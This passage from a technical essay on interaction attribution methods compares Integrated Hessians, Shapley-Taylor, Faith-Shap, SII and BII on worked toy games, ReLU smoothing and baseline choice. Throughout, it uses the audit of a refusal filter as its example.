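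In practice, implementations approximate the double integral with a sum over points on the path. Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 points were always enough for the scores to sum to roughly the right total, and about 50 were often enough.

### The weight along the path

The two path variables enter the formula only through their product u = αβ. If α and β are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that their product is at most u is u − u ln u, and the density is the derivative of that, −ln u. Together with the factor αβ this turns the double integral into a single one:

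pair score = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) · ∫ (−2u ln u) · ∂_ij f(b + u(x − b)) du.

The weight is zero at both ends of the path, so curvature at the input itself does not contribute. The weight peaks at u = 1/e, about 37% of the way from the baseline to the input, and roughly 60% of it lies in the half nearer the baseline.

The weight in IH also adds up to 1/2, while the weights of the four Shapley-style pair scores each add up to 1. When the second derivative is constant, IH therefore gives a pair only half the score that the other four give it. By completeness, the other half must be assigned to other terms.

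### ReLU networks and smoothing

Many networks use the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which makes them piecewise linear. Their second derivatives are zero within each linear region and do not exist at the boundaries between regions. All of the interaction comes from these boundaries, but a path normally crosses them only at isolated points, so the integrals do not capture it.

The function f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), where x1 and x2 go from 0 (masked) to 1 (present), equals the AND filter on the four masked inputs. IG gives each feature 1/2. The IH formulas, applied directly, wrongly give the pair 0 and give each feature a main effect of about 0.15. These scores sum to about 0.31, but the output rises by 1, so completeness fails too.

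Janizek and colleagues get around this by swapping each ReLU for a smooth approximation called softplus after training:

softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(λz)) / λ.

The paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which gives the function's mirror image. Softplus rounds off the crease, and a larger λ makes the bend tighter. The second derivative becomes a bump around where the crease was, and the bump's area stays the same however narrow it gets. In the example, as λ grows, the pair score approaches 0.35 and each main effect approaches 0.33, so the total is correct again.

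However, the scores now describe the smoothed network. To justify the swap, Janizek and colleagues cite a proof by Dombrowski and others that it barely changes a network's outputs and single-feature attributions. That proof does not cover second derivatives, which IH uses and which the swap changes from zero to nonzero. In the example with λ = 10, one phrase on its own raises the refusal score to 0.07, where the original filter gives 0, and the discrete derivative of the pair drops from 1 to 0.86. With λ = 1 it drops to 0.24. The rise from the fully masked input to the full input stays at exactly 1 for every λ, so checking that the scores sum to the original network's output difference would not reveal the change.

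Heavy smoothing saves computing time. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues derive a bound on the number of path points needed for a given accuracy, and the bound grows with the square of λ. In their tests on random networks with five and ten hidden layers, smoother versions also needed fewer points. But anyone who smooths a filter before auditing it should compare the original and smoothed versions on the masked inputs. Some networks, such as the small language model DistilBERT, need no smoothing because their activation functions already have continuous second derivatives.

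### The XOR example

Janizek and colleagues illustrate the benefit of IH with a network that computes XOR. The network's output is high when exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. The baseline is (0, 0).

For the input (0, 0), every IG score is zero because nothing differs from the baseline. The scores are also zero for (1, 1). They must sum to zero because the output equals its baseline value, and they must be equal because the features are interchangeable. Shapley values are zero for both inputs for the same reasons. IH distinguishes the two inputs. Its matrix is all zeros at (0, 0), while at (1, 1) each main effect is +5.48 and each off-diagonal entry is −5.48. The main effects show that each feature raises the output, and the negative interactions cancel those increases.

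The example also counts against the simpler method of computing the Hessian only at the input, without integrating along a path. The XOR network's output is saturated, or flat, at all four on/off inputs, so every second derivative there is zero and the method finds no interaction.

Saturation can also give pair scores a surprising sign. In a DistilBERT model trained to classify film reviews, the adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" interact positively, although each one makes the review more negative. The model is already 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" is negative, and adding the other three adjectives raises its confidence only to 99.84%. The adjectives are substitutes, like the phrases in the OR filter, but their pair scores are positive because they lower the output.

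We can replace the XOR network with the formula f = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. At (1, 1), IH gives each feature a main effect of 1/2 and the pair a score of −1. These values have the right signs but are half the size they should be, since turning on one feature alone raises the output by 1 and the pair's Möbius coefficient is −2.

### Interactions that leak into main effects

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain this error using synergy functions. The synergy function of a set of features is its Möbius coefficient, treated as a function of the input x. With baseline zero, the function a + b·x1² + c·sin(x2) + d·x1·x2² has four synergy functions: the constant a, b·x1² for feature 1, c·sin(x2) for feature 2, and d·x1·x2² for the pair. The last is a pure interaction because it is zero whenever either feature is at its baseline. They prove that every function splits into pure interactions in exactly one way.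 As a test, they propose that a method that scores groups of up to k features should credit a pure interaction among k or fewer features only to its own group.

IH fails this test even for the simple product f = x1·x2. At (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, it assigns 1/2 to the pair and a main effect of 1/4 to each feature, although changing either feature alone from the baseline leaves the output at zero.

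A rule for monomials (products of powers, such as x1·x2²) explains why. Let m_i be the exponent of feature i and M the sum of all the exponents. IG gives feature i the share m_i/M of the monomial. IH applies IG twice, so it multiplies two such shares:

main effect = m_i² / M², pair score = 2 · m_i · m_j / M².

For x1·x2, the first step gives each feature x1·x2/2. That amount still depends on the feature's own value, so the second step assigns half of it back to the same feature. Models with a convergent Taylor series are sums of monomials. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that a linear method's scores on monomials determine its scores on all such models, provided its scores for longer and longer Taylor approximations converge to its score for the model.

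IH can assign a large main effect to a feature that has no effect of its own. Baniecki and colleagues give the example of x1 + x1·x2², where feature 2 matters only through its interaction with feature 1. At (1, 1), IH gives feature 2 a main effect of 4/9, as much as it gives the pair. They found the same fault when they applied IH to a 760-parameter transformer they had trained to add and subtract small integers. IH assigned a main effect to a minus sign, which means nothing until a number follows it.

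None of this contradicts the IH axioms. Janizek and colleagues guarantee that a feature's main effect equals its IG score if the feature interacts with no other, but they have no axiom for the opposite case, a feature that acts only through interactions. They also offer two readings of Γ(i, j), and the leak is a problem for only one of them. If Γ(i, j) measures how much the value of feature j explains the IG score of feature i, then a nonzero Γ(1, 1) for x1·x2 is correct, because feature 1's score does depend on feature 1. The nonzero value is misleading if someone reads the diagonal as what a feature does without the others. An auditor who read it that way for a filter that computes x1·x2 would report that "strangle" is suspicious by itself, which one run of the model would disprove.

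### Augmented IH and its cost

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a repair, augmented IH, which first credits each one-feature or two-feature synergy directly to that feature or pair. It then applies ordinary IH to the remaining effects, which all involve three or more features. For x1·x2, the pair now gets 1 and each feature gets 0. In the XOR formula, each feature gets +1 and the pair gets −2.

Those are the Möbius coefficients, which can be computed from masked inputs without gradients. In a model whose effects involve at most two features, augmented IH therefore gives the same scores as Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. With 500 features, computing the synergies of all single features and pairs also requires running the model on about 125,000 masked inputs. Janizek and colleagues designed IH partly to avoid that many separate runs.

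Augmented IH still assigns part of an interaction among three or more features to the individual features. For x1·x2·x3, it gives each feature 1/9 and each pair 2/9. Shapley-Taylor's interaction distribution axiom forbids this, so how bad it is depends on whether one accepts that axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn leave the choice to the user and offer a second method, Sum of Powers, that satisfies the axiom. It divides every monomial with more than two features entirely among pairs, giving more to pairs with larger exponents.

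### What gradients can add

Gradients are useful when features contribute to an interaction in different ways. Consider f = x1^100 · x2 at (2, 2) with baseline zero, where the output is 2^101. Masking either feature makes the output zero, so the masked outputs are those of an AND filter multiplied by a constant. Any symmetric method that uses only these outputs must give the features equal credit, and the Shapley value gives each feature half. IG, which uses gradients, gives feature 1 100/101 of the output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the even split unsophisticated given the function's formula.

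Whether they are right depends on the intervention. Halving x1 divides the output by 2^100, while halving x2 divides it by only 2. Feature 1 therefore matters far more to someone who can reduce the features gradually, but both matter equally to someone who can only remove them.

IH gains little from this advantage. On the same function, it attributes 98% of the output to feature 1's main effect and only 2% to the pair, although the whole output comes from their interaction. The table compares the methods on the simple product and on a lopsided three-feature term, with every feature going from 0 to 1.

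| Method | x1·x2: x1 alone | x1·x2: pair | x1^100·x2·x3: x1 alone | x1^100·x2·x3: x1 and x2 | x1^100·x2·x3: x2 and x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IH | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.961 | 0.019 | 0.0002 |
| Augmented IH | 0 | 1 | 0.961 | 0.019 | 0.0002 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.010 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Only Sum of Powers keeps the three-way effect out of the single scores and still registers that x1 dominates it.

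Gradient methods can also distinguish models that give identical outputs on every masked input. The filters x1·x2 and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) have the same value function, so every index in the previous section gives them the same scores. IH gives the pair 0.5 in the first and, after light smoothing, about 0.35 in the second. The difference comes entirely from inputs between the corners. These are real inputs for a blood pressure reading, but for a prompt they are vectors partway between a blank and the embedding of "strangle", which no user can type. An auditor therefore learns little from the extra information about requests that the filter will receive. Janizek and colleagues also note that others have manipulated single-feature explanations, including IG, and expect IH to be vulnerable too.

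### Successors from 2026

Baniecki and colleagues stop the leak by changing the second step. IH varies feature i while measuring how feature j affects i's score. Their Meta-IG keeps feature i at its actual value, masks the other features in all combinations, and computes the Shapley value of j for the IG score of i. The result is directional, so j's effect on i's score can differ from i's effect on j's score. In x1 + x1·x2² at (1, 1), feature 2 adds 1/3 to the score of feature 1, and feature 1 adds 2/3 to the score of feature 2. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the two effects always sum to the pair's Sum of Powers score.

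*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) keeps each Möbius coefficient whole and uses the path only to divide it among the features involved. It cuts each feature's move from baseline to input into small steps, treats every step as a player, and adds up the Shapley values of a feature's steps. One step per feature gives the usual equal split, and the result approaches the IG split as the number of steps grows. For x1·x2², the shares go from 1/2 each to 1/3 for x1 and 2/3 for x2.

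Belahcen and Mussard call the second answer the ground truth and the equal split biased, but 1/3 and 2/3 are just what the IG rule gives, so the test assumes the rule it is meant to support. Their medical example has the same problem. In a model of heart disease, cholesterol, maximum heart rate and an electrocardiogram reading share an interaction worth 0.0103. An equal split credits cholesterol with +0.0034, while Aumann-SHAP gives it −0.0044. They describe the positive figure as a sign error that could misdirect treatment, but it is safer to say that two accounting rules disagree. The disagreement does affect practice, since the two rules ranked the features differently for 17 of 138 applicants in German credit data.

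Aumann-SHAP is less useful for words. When a feature has no meaningful intermediate values, the method uses a weighted mix of the outputs with and without the feature. If every feature is like this, the path runs through the multilinear extension again and the shares are equal.

The Hessian of a large language model is hard to compute because of its size. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), with 4,000 numbers per token, has a Hessian with 16 trillion entries. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) avoids building it by computing only its product with chosen vectors, which takes much less computation. The method adds each token's resulting curvature score to a measure of how far masking the token changes the prediction, and weights the sum by how much attention flows from the token to the word being predicted.

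HETA gives each token one nonnegative score and doesn't score pairs. Pramanik and colleagues describe its curvature part as capturing interactions, but that part uses only each token's own block of the Hessian and omits the second derivatives between tokens that IH's pair formula uses. It also measures curvature only at the input, where the XOR network had none.

Hessian-vector products would suit IH well because, at each point on the path, one product gives the terms that link a chosen word to every other word in the prompt. An auditor interested only in "strangle" could therefore get all of its pair scores from a few hundred products.

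## Worked examples in which the indices disagree

It is hard to see why two indices disagree about a large model, because nobody knows in advance how its features combine. Part of the case for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap therefore rests on toy games that a reader can check by hand. Dhamdhere and colleagues use two such games to argue against SII, and Tsai and colleagues use two others to argue mostly against Shapley-Taylor. Within each game, the model, the baseline and the order of explanation (two) are fixed, so only the index differs.

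The games are also symmetric, meaning the output depends only on how many features are present. I write v(3) for the output with any three features present. In each game, every pair gets the same score as every other pair, and likewise for individual features.

### A bonus for three phrases

Suppose a filter gives a request one point of suspicion for each of three phrases that appears, plus c extra points if all three appear. Its score is x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1·x2·x3, where each x is 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if it is masked.

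| Index | Single phrase | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | c/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 1 − c/6 | c/2 |
| n-Shapley (SII with corrected single scores) | 1 − c/6 | c/2 |
| IH | 1 + c/9 | 2c/9 |

In every row, the three single scores and three pair scores sum to 3 + c, as efficiency requires.

A pair's discrete derivative is 0 when the third phrase is masked and c when it is present. SII and Faith-Shap weight those two contexts equally, which gives c/2. Shapley-Taylor gives c/3 because the third phrase comes before both of the others in only a third of its random orders. IH applies a single-feature method twice, which returns a third of the bonus to the individual phrases. Gradients don't cause this, since Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's Recursive Shapley, which applies the Shapley value to its own output using only masked inputs, produces the same scores as IH here.

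Dhamdhere and colleagues expect each phrase to get 1 and the three pairs to share c equally, as under Shapley-Taylor. The SII pair scores add up to 3c/2, half as much again as the bonus itself. For the single scores, they use the same correction as n-Shapley values at order 2. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the result as 1 − c/3 in both the preprint and the published version, but their own definition gives a different number:

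- The Shapley value of a phrase is 1 + c/3, its own point plus a third of the bonus.
- Each phrase belongs to two pairs, and half of their combined score is 1/2 · (c/2 + c/2) = c/2.
- The difference is 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6.

The corrected scores sum to the required total, since 3 · (1 − c/6) + 3 · c/2 = 3 + c. With 1 − c/3, they would sum to only 3 + c/2.

Their objection that the single scores can have the wrong sign still holds, but the sign changes at c = 6 instead of c = 3. The objection also applies to Faith-Shap, which has the same single scores in this game. With c = 12, Faith-Shap gives each phrase a single score of −1, even though adding a phrase always raises the filter's score by at least 1.

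Shapley-Taylor gives tidier single scores than Faith-Shap but is less accurate on requests with two phrases. With c = 12, its scores for such a request add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, while Faith-Shap's add up to 4 and the filter outputs 2. Over all the partly masked requests, the squared error is 48 for Shapley-Taylor and 24 for Faith-Shap.

A large negative c reverses the problem. With c = −12, IH assigns each phrase −1/3 and Faith-Shap assigns it 3, although each phrase adds exactly 1 on its own.

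### A majority of three

The majority game outputs 1 if at least half of the features are present and 0 otherwise, so with three features at least two must be present. The third feature reverses the sign of the interaction between the other two. Their discrete derivative is +1 when the third is masked, because both are needed, and −1 when it is present, because either is enough.

| Index | Single feature | Pair |
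|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/3 | 0 |
| SII | 1/3 | 0 |
| BII | 1/2 | 0 |

SII, Faith-Shap and BII weight the two contexts equally, so +1 and −1 cancel. Shapley-Taylor gives twice as much weight to the context without the third feature, so its value is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

Dhamdhere and colleagues regard majority as a matter of interaction alone, since no feature achieves anything by itself, and they find SII's zero for every pair unexpected. They are right that an auditor who read the zero as "these features do not interact" would be mistaken. But the Shapley-Taylor scores can mislead too, as two other models show:

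- A model that outputs one third for each feature present has no interactions at all. Faith-Shap gives it the same scores as majority: 1/3 for each feature and 0 for each pair.
- A model that outputs 1 only when all three features are present gets the same Shapley-Taylor scores as majority: 0 for each feature and 1/3 for each pair.

At order 2, Faith-Shap gives majority the same scores as simple addition, while Shapley-Taylor gives it the same scores as a three-way AND. Each index gives different scores to the two models that the other scores identically. Faith-Shap fits majority better, with a squared error of 2/3 against 4/3, even though its interaction scores are all zero.

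SII also gives the triple a score of −2. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this number non-intuitive, but it follows from the recursive axiom, under which the triple's score is the pair's interaction with the third feature present (−1) minus its interaction with that feature absent (+1). Their complaint about larger majority games is harder to answer. As features are added, the sum of all SII scores grows without limit in magnitude and alternates in sign, while the output being explained stays at 1, so the scores can't be read as shares of the output.

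The efficient indices agree at order three because they all equal the Möbius coefficients, which are 0 for each feature, 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple.

### What SII sees in a symmetric game

SII gives zero to every pair in a majority game with three or more features, and a short calculation shows why. Let d be the number of features, and let m(t) = v(t + 1) − v(t) be the marginal contribution of the next feature when t are already present. A pair's discrete derivative with t other features present is

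v(t + 2) − 2v(t + 1) + v(t) = m(t + 1) − m(t).

SII gives the same total weight, 1/(d − 1), to each context size from 0 to d − 2. When we add up the differences, every intermediate marginal contribution cancels:

SII pair score = [m(d − 1) − m(0)] / (d − 1).

When all features are interchangeable, the Shapley interaction index of a pair is the marginal contribution of the last feature to arrive minus that of the first, divided by d − 1, where d is the number of features. In a majority game with at least three features, neither the first nor the last feature changes the outcome, so the index is 0.

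Shapley-Taylor uses even less of the game. Its single scores are v(1) − v(0), and efficiency then fixes the pair score:

Shapley-Taylor pair score = [v(d) − v(0) − d · (v(1) − v(0))] / [d(d − 1)/2].

In a symmetric game with eleven features, changing the output for every coalition size from two to nine would therefore not affect either index's pair score, but it would change the pair scores from Faith-Shap and BII.

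Similar formulas hold for the average score over all pairs when a model is not symmetric. Averaging the model over every relabeling of its features produces a symmetric game in which, by linearity and symmetry, every pair's score equals the model's average pair score. The average SII score is therefore the average drop in output from removing one feature from the full input, minus the average rise from adding one to the fully masked input, with the difference divided by d − 1. An auditor can compute this average exactly with only 2d + 2 runs of the model and use it to check SII scores estimated by sampling.

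In the four-feature majority game, all four indices give different pair scores. The game's value is 1 when at least two features are present and 0 otherwise, so a pair's discrete derivative is +1 with no other features present, −1 with one and 0 with both. The pair scores are +1/6 for Shapley-Taylor, 0 for SII, −1/10 for Faith-Shap and −1/4 for BII.

### Eleven people on a task

Tsai and colleagues describe a task that needs at least two people. Each person contributes 1, and each pair of people costs the group p because the two may fail to cooperate. One person alone produces nothing. For a group of s people, with s at least two,

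v(s) = s − p · s(s − 1)/2.

With eleven people and p = 0.1, the pair scores differ in sign. The table shows how much weight each index gives to contexts of each size.

| Others present | Discrete derivative | Shapley-Taylor | SII | Faith-Shap | BII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.9 | 18.2% | 10% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| 1 | −1.1 | 16.4% | 10% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| 2 to 9 | −0.1 | 65.5% | 80% | 87.3% | 98.0% |
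| **Pair score** | | **+0.1** | **0** | **−0.091** | **−0.114** |

(Tsai and colleagues print the BII score as −0.113; it is −0.1137 before rounding.)

When at least two others are present, a pair's discrete derivative is always −p. The exceptions, with no others or one other present, arise because a person working alone produces 0 instead of 1. With no others present, the pair looks highly complementary because neither person produces anything alone. With one other present, the derivative falls below −p because either member of the pair could add the lone worker's missing unit of output by joining, but that unit can be added only once.

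This rule shifts a pair score by an amount that depends on the weights in the top two rows. The shift is +0.2 under Shapley-Taylor, +0.1 under SII, +0.009 under Faith-Shap and −0.014 under BII. The pair score is this shift minus p, so it is positive under Shapley-Taylor when p is below 0.2, under SII when p is below 0.1, under Faith-Shap when p is below about 0.009, and never under BII.

At p = 0.2, every Shapley-Taylor score is zero, for both single people and pairs, because v(0), v(1) and v(11) are all zero in the formula above. The scores are zero even though a group of five or six produces 3. The other indices give pair scores of −0.1 (SII), −0.191 (Faith-Shap) and −0.214 (BII).

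Tsai and colleagues expect a score of about 1 for each person and −p for each pair. Faith-Shap comes close, giving each person 0.95 at both values of p. For a group of five at p = 0.1, the true output is 4; the Faith-Shap scores predict 3.86 and the Shapley-Taylor scores predict 1. For a person working alone, the true output is 0, which Shapley-Taylor predicts exactly, while Faith-Shap predicts 0.95.

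At p = 0.2, BII gives each person 0.009 and each pair −0.214. These scores could suggest that forming a group only does harm, but every group of two to ten people produces something. Faith-Banzhaf, which fits the single and pair scores together, gives each person 1.08.

### A family with wind turbines

The fourth game tests the opposite kind of exception. A family of eleven owns one wind turbine, and each member decides whether to manage one. Every turbine earns 3. Building x turbines costs x + 2 log(x + 1), with the natural logarithm, so each additional turbine costs less than the one before. If exactly one member takes part, the cost is 0 because the family already has a turbine. The payoff is therefore 0 for nobody, 3 for one member and, for larger groups,

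v(s) = 3s − (s + 2 log(s + 1)) = 2s − 2 log(s + 1).

In the preprint, the value function has a minus sign before the logarithm inside the brackets, which would add the discount term to revenue. The cost formula is the correct one, because it reproduces the published scores. For example, it gives v(11) = 17.03 and a Shapley value of 17.03/11 = 1.55, whereas the printed function would give 2.45.

Tsai and colleagues expect a positive interaction because the cost of each additional turbine falls. Faith-Shap gives the pair +0.07 and BII gives +0.09, but SII gives −0.12 and Shapley-Taylor −0.29.

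The first member adds 3 and the last adds 1.83, so the identity gives an SII score of (1.83 − 3)/10 = −0.12, which is negative because the last member adds less than the first. The falling costs in between affect the score only through that last step. Shapley-Taylor gives each member an individual score of 3, for a total of 33. The whole family earns only 17.03, so the scores of the 55 pairs must sum to −15.97.

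Again, a single exception in each game causes most of the disagreement between the indices. The next table shows the results for both eleven-player games without it, so that a lone worker produces 1 and a lone family member pays the ordinary cost.

| Index | Task, no exception | Task as defined | Turbines, no exception | Turbines as defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.19 | −0.29 |
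| SII | −0.10 | 0 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.10 | −0.09 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| BII | −0.10 | −0.11 | +0.06 | +0.09 |

Without the exceptions, all four indices agree on the sign in both games. In the task they agree exactly, because no effect then involves more than two people. With the exceptions included, the four pair scores differ, so Tsai and colleagues cannot be right when they later describe both games as having no effects above order 2. In the task at p = 0.1, the exception alone gives every group of three a Möbius coefficient of −3.

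The exceptions occur only in groups of one, which make up eleven of the 2,048 possible groups. They strongly affect Shapley-Taylor and SII because these indices put much more weight on small contexts. In an audit, groups of one correspond to requests with all but one phrase blanked out. A filter may behave oddly on such fragments, which can reverse the sign of a pair score under these two indices.

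### Whether intuition can choose an index

Both papers argue from the scores a reader would expect, and both expectations are reasonable. In the bonus game, each phrase visibly has a coefficient of 1, so −1 would be a strange score. In the task at p = 0.1, a person raises the output of any group of one to nine others, so a score of 0 looks too low.

However, each expectation already depends on a view about which contexts matter. Dhamdhere and colleagues judge a phrase by what it does alone. Tsai and colleagues grant that zero might seem a good score for a person who can do nothing alone, but they reject that view because they want scores to reflect larger groups too. A reader who accepts their reason has rejected Shapley-Taylor's scores for single features before seeing any numbers. In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that the weights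 in any single-feature index reflect an assumption about which groups are more likely or more relevant. They also describe the choice of index as understudied.

In the turbine game, the expected sign of the interaction depends on how many family members are already taking part. Tsai and colleagues expect a positive interaction, which fits a family with several members already taking part. When the other nine are taking part, the discrete derivative for the remaining two is +0.017. But the second member to join lowers the family's payoff from 3 to 1.80, because the free turbine no longer counts. For two members deciding whether to start together, the discrete derivative is −4.2, and a negative score is the useful answer.

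I therefore don't think intuition can establish that one index is correct, but it can show that an index doesn't suit a stated purpose. Shapley-Taylor scores are unsuitable for predicting the output of medium-sized groups in the task, and Faith-Shap scores are unsuitable for finding out what one phrase does alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn similarly doubt that a single best method exists and recommend choosing by the goal, for instance a method like Shapley-Taylor when searching for strong interactions of one particular size.

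When two of SII, BII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give a pair of features scores with opposite signs for the same model and baseline, the features must reinforce each other in some contexts and weaken each other in others. This is because all four indices give every context a positive weight in their pair scores, so if the pair's discrete derivative had the same sign in every context, all four scores would have that sign. An auditor who finds opposite signs should report the contexts separately instead of picking a score.

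Indices can agree and still miss an interaction. In the three-feature majority game, SII, BII and Faith-Shap all report zero for a pair whose discrete derivative is never zero. With all three features present, the derivative is −1, because removing either member of the pair changes nothing but removing both drops the output from 1 to 0. If the game were a filter and the features were phrases in a request, an auditor who masked one phrase at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. A negative score for the pair could help the auditor notice this mistake, but none of the four indices gives one, and Shapley-Taylor gives a positive score.

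## How the baseline changes the score

The comparisons so far varied the index and kept the baseline fixed, but changing the baseline can change a score just as much. With only two features, SII, BII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all give the pair the same score, its discrete derivative, so the baseline can change the score even though the choice among these indices can't.

Take f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), with a baseline (b1, b2). The four outputs are 1 with both features kept, b2 with only x1 kept, b1 with only x2 kept, and b1·b2 with both masked. The pair's score is therefore

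1 − b2 − b1 + b1·b2 = (1 − b1)(1 − b2).

The table shows the scores from the efficient Shapley-style indices for four baselines.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | x1 alone | x2 alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The model outputs 0 at three of these baselines, so the attributions must explain a rise of 1 in each case, but the pair's interaction score is 1, 0 or −1 depending on the baseline. The score is negative for (2, 0) because restoring x1 lowers it from 2 to 1, which halves the increase in output from restoring x2.

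Averaging over baselines can hide an interaction. If the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0) are equally likely, the average pair score is 0, and x2 gets the whole rise of 1. A reader would conclude that the features do not interact, although the interaction has size 1 against either baseline. Biologists have met the same problem with mutations. *The context-dependence of mutations* (2015) reports a mutation that changes a protein's binding energy by 2.05 kcal/mol with its normal binding partner and by −1.71 kcal/mol with a mutated one. The average effect across the two partners is close to zero.

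For a term c·x1·x2 with independent features, Oh gives the average interaction as c(x1 − μ1)(x2 − μ2), where μ1 and μ2 are the features' averages in the data. The sign therefore depends on which side of each average the input lies. In Oh's model of medical insurance costs, the interaction between smoking and a person's other features averaged +$7,198 for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and −$8,804 for smokers with a lower index. The second figure is negative because the baseline population includes many people with a higher index. If a model adds a surcharge only for smokers with an index above 30, a smoker below 30 has no interaction when compared with a non-smoker below 30. Because positive and negative interactions can cancel when averaged, Oh also reports the average absolute interaction.

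### Three meanings of "absent"

Using a fixed baseline means comparing the input with one specific alternative. The resulting scores show which changes, alone or together, account for the difference between the two outputs. The method also requires little compute, since each masked input needs only one run of the model.

However, the alternative may be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With an all-zero baseline, a man's gender scores 0 if the data code male as 0, and −10 if they code male as 1, even though neither the model nor the man has changed. Recoding can also remove an interaction. If x2 in the product above is a yes/no feature and someone swaps its codes, a zero baseline now stands for what used to be x2 = 1. The pair's score drops from 1 to 0, and x1 gets all the credit.

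Interventional masking draws the missing features from the data independently of the features that remain, then averages the model's outputs. It measures how the model responds, on average, when someone sets the remaining features to given values. The resulting score can differ from the score with the average input as a fixed baseline. For the product at (1, 1), the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 2) each give a pair score of 1, so the average score is 1, but their midpoint, (1, 1), gives a score of 0.

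Conditional masking draws the missing features only from cases that match the remaining features. Averaging the model's output over these draws gives the output we should expect if we know only the remaining features. Chen and colleagues point out that this average is hard to estimate. Conditional masking also gives credit to features the model may not use if they are correlated with features it does use.

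### Masking words

For text, it is hard to find a stand-in that carries no information, and each common choice changes more than the word it replaces.

Deletion puts words next to each other that were apart. For example, deleting "the weeds without hurting" from "How do I strangle the weeds without hurting a person?" leaves "How do I strangle a person?" A good filter would allow the original and refuse the shortened version, so the scores would partly reflect a request that the user never made. *LEX-EC* (2026), a framework for auditing how language models classify personality, uses an underscore as a placeholder to avoid both this problem and the associations that unrelated replacement words would bring.

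Masking part of a word or number can turn it into a different one. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models' predictions from tables written out as text, gives the example of "Age: 50" becoming "Age: 0". To avoid this, it removes the whole field.

A mask token is probably a cleaner baseline only if the model was trained to treat it as missing information. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token and describes the result as free of out-of-distribution artifacts, which are distortions caused by inputs unlike the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this for many models. Its diffusion language model learns by predicting masked tokens, so the mask token comes to mean "no information here". Autoregressive models, which predict text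 one token after another, have no such trained baseline. They never learned to treat zero vectors or padding tokens as missing information either.

Replacing a word's embedding with zeros keeps the other words in place. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, does this while preserving the sequence length and the attention mask, which controls the positions the model can read. The model still processes the masked position, but the zeros there don't represent a word.

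An auditor can avoid meaningless inputs by using real words as the baseline, but the scores then depend on which words are chosen. Suppose the filter also refuses "How do I strangle my neighbor?" and allows any request without "strangle". If "my neighbor" replaces "a person" in the baseline, the pair "strangle" and "a person" scores 0 and "strangle" alone scores 1. If "Christmas lights" replaces "a person" instead, the pair scores 1. The pair's score changes because the filter still refuses when the victim is a different person but allows the request when the victim is replaced with an object.

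### How exposed each index is

Of the four indices compared here, Shapley-Taylor depends most on heavily masked inputs. Its lower-order scores are computed with every feature outside the group masked. In its pair scores at order 2, a third of the other features are present on average, compared with half for SII, Faith-Shap and BII. In a long prompt, inputs that mask more than nine tenths of the other words get about 19% of the weight under Shapley-Taylor, 10% under SII, 3% under Faith-Shap and almost none under BII.

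The baseline matters because a model may give a strong score even to an almost blank input. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) explains how a sentiment model rates the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the model gives the full sentence 0.81 but already gives the baseline 0.54, so the attribution scores have to account for a rise of only 0.28.

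To compare the indices, suppose a filter's output is 0.5 too high on a completely masked request and unaffected on all other inputs. If the request has 20 phrases, this one error shifts the scores as follows.

| Index | Shift in each single score | Shift in each pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | −0.5 | +0.05 |
| SII | −0.025 | +0.026 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.093 | +0.007 |
| BII | −0.000001 | +0.000002 |

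The pair scores shift only slightly because the blank request affects each one through a single context, the one with no other phrases present. Shapley-Taylor's single-phrase scores shift by the full error in the output on the blank request, so an auditor who plans to use them should check that output first.

BII still depends on the baseline. Every pair score uses inputs in which at least one member of the pair is masked, and BII also masks half of the other features on average. In the two-feature example, changing the baseline changes BII from 1 to −1, just like the other scores.

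IH depends on the baseline through the line it follows from the baseline to the input. Changing one coordinate of the baseline moves every point on that line except the input. For x1·x2, IH's pair score goes from 0.5 with baseline (0, 0) to −0.5 with (2, 0). In a more nonlinear model, the new line may also pass through regions where the model behaves differently.

Janizek and colleagues offer a variant called Expected Hessians for cases without a natural baseline. It averages scores over baselines drawn from the training data. This removes the need to pick a single baseline, but positive and negative scores can still cancel in the average, as 0.5 and −0.5 do here.

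### Correlated features and impossible inputs

Masking one feature at a time can create impossible inputs. In the California housing data, giving a San Francisco home the latitude of a Los Angeles home places it in the Pacific Ocean. The model still returns a price, but its training did not determine what that price should be.

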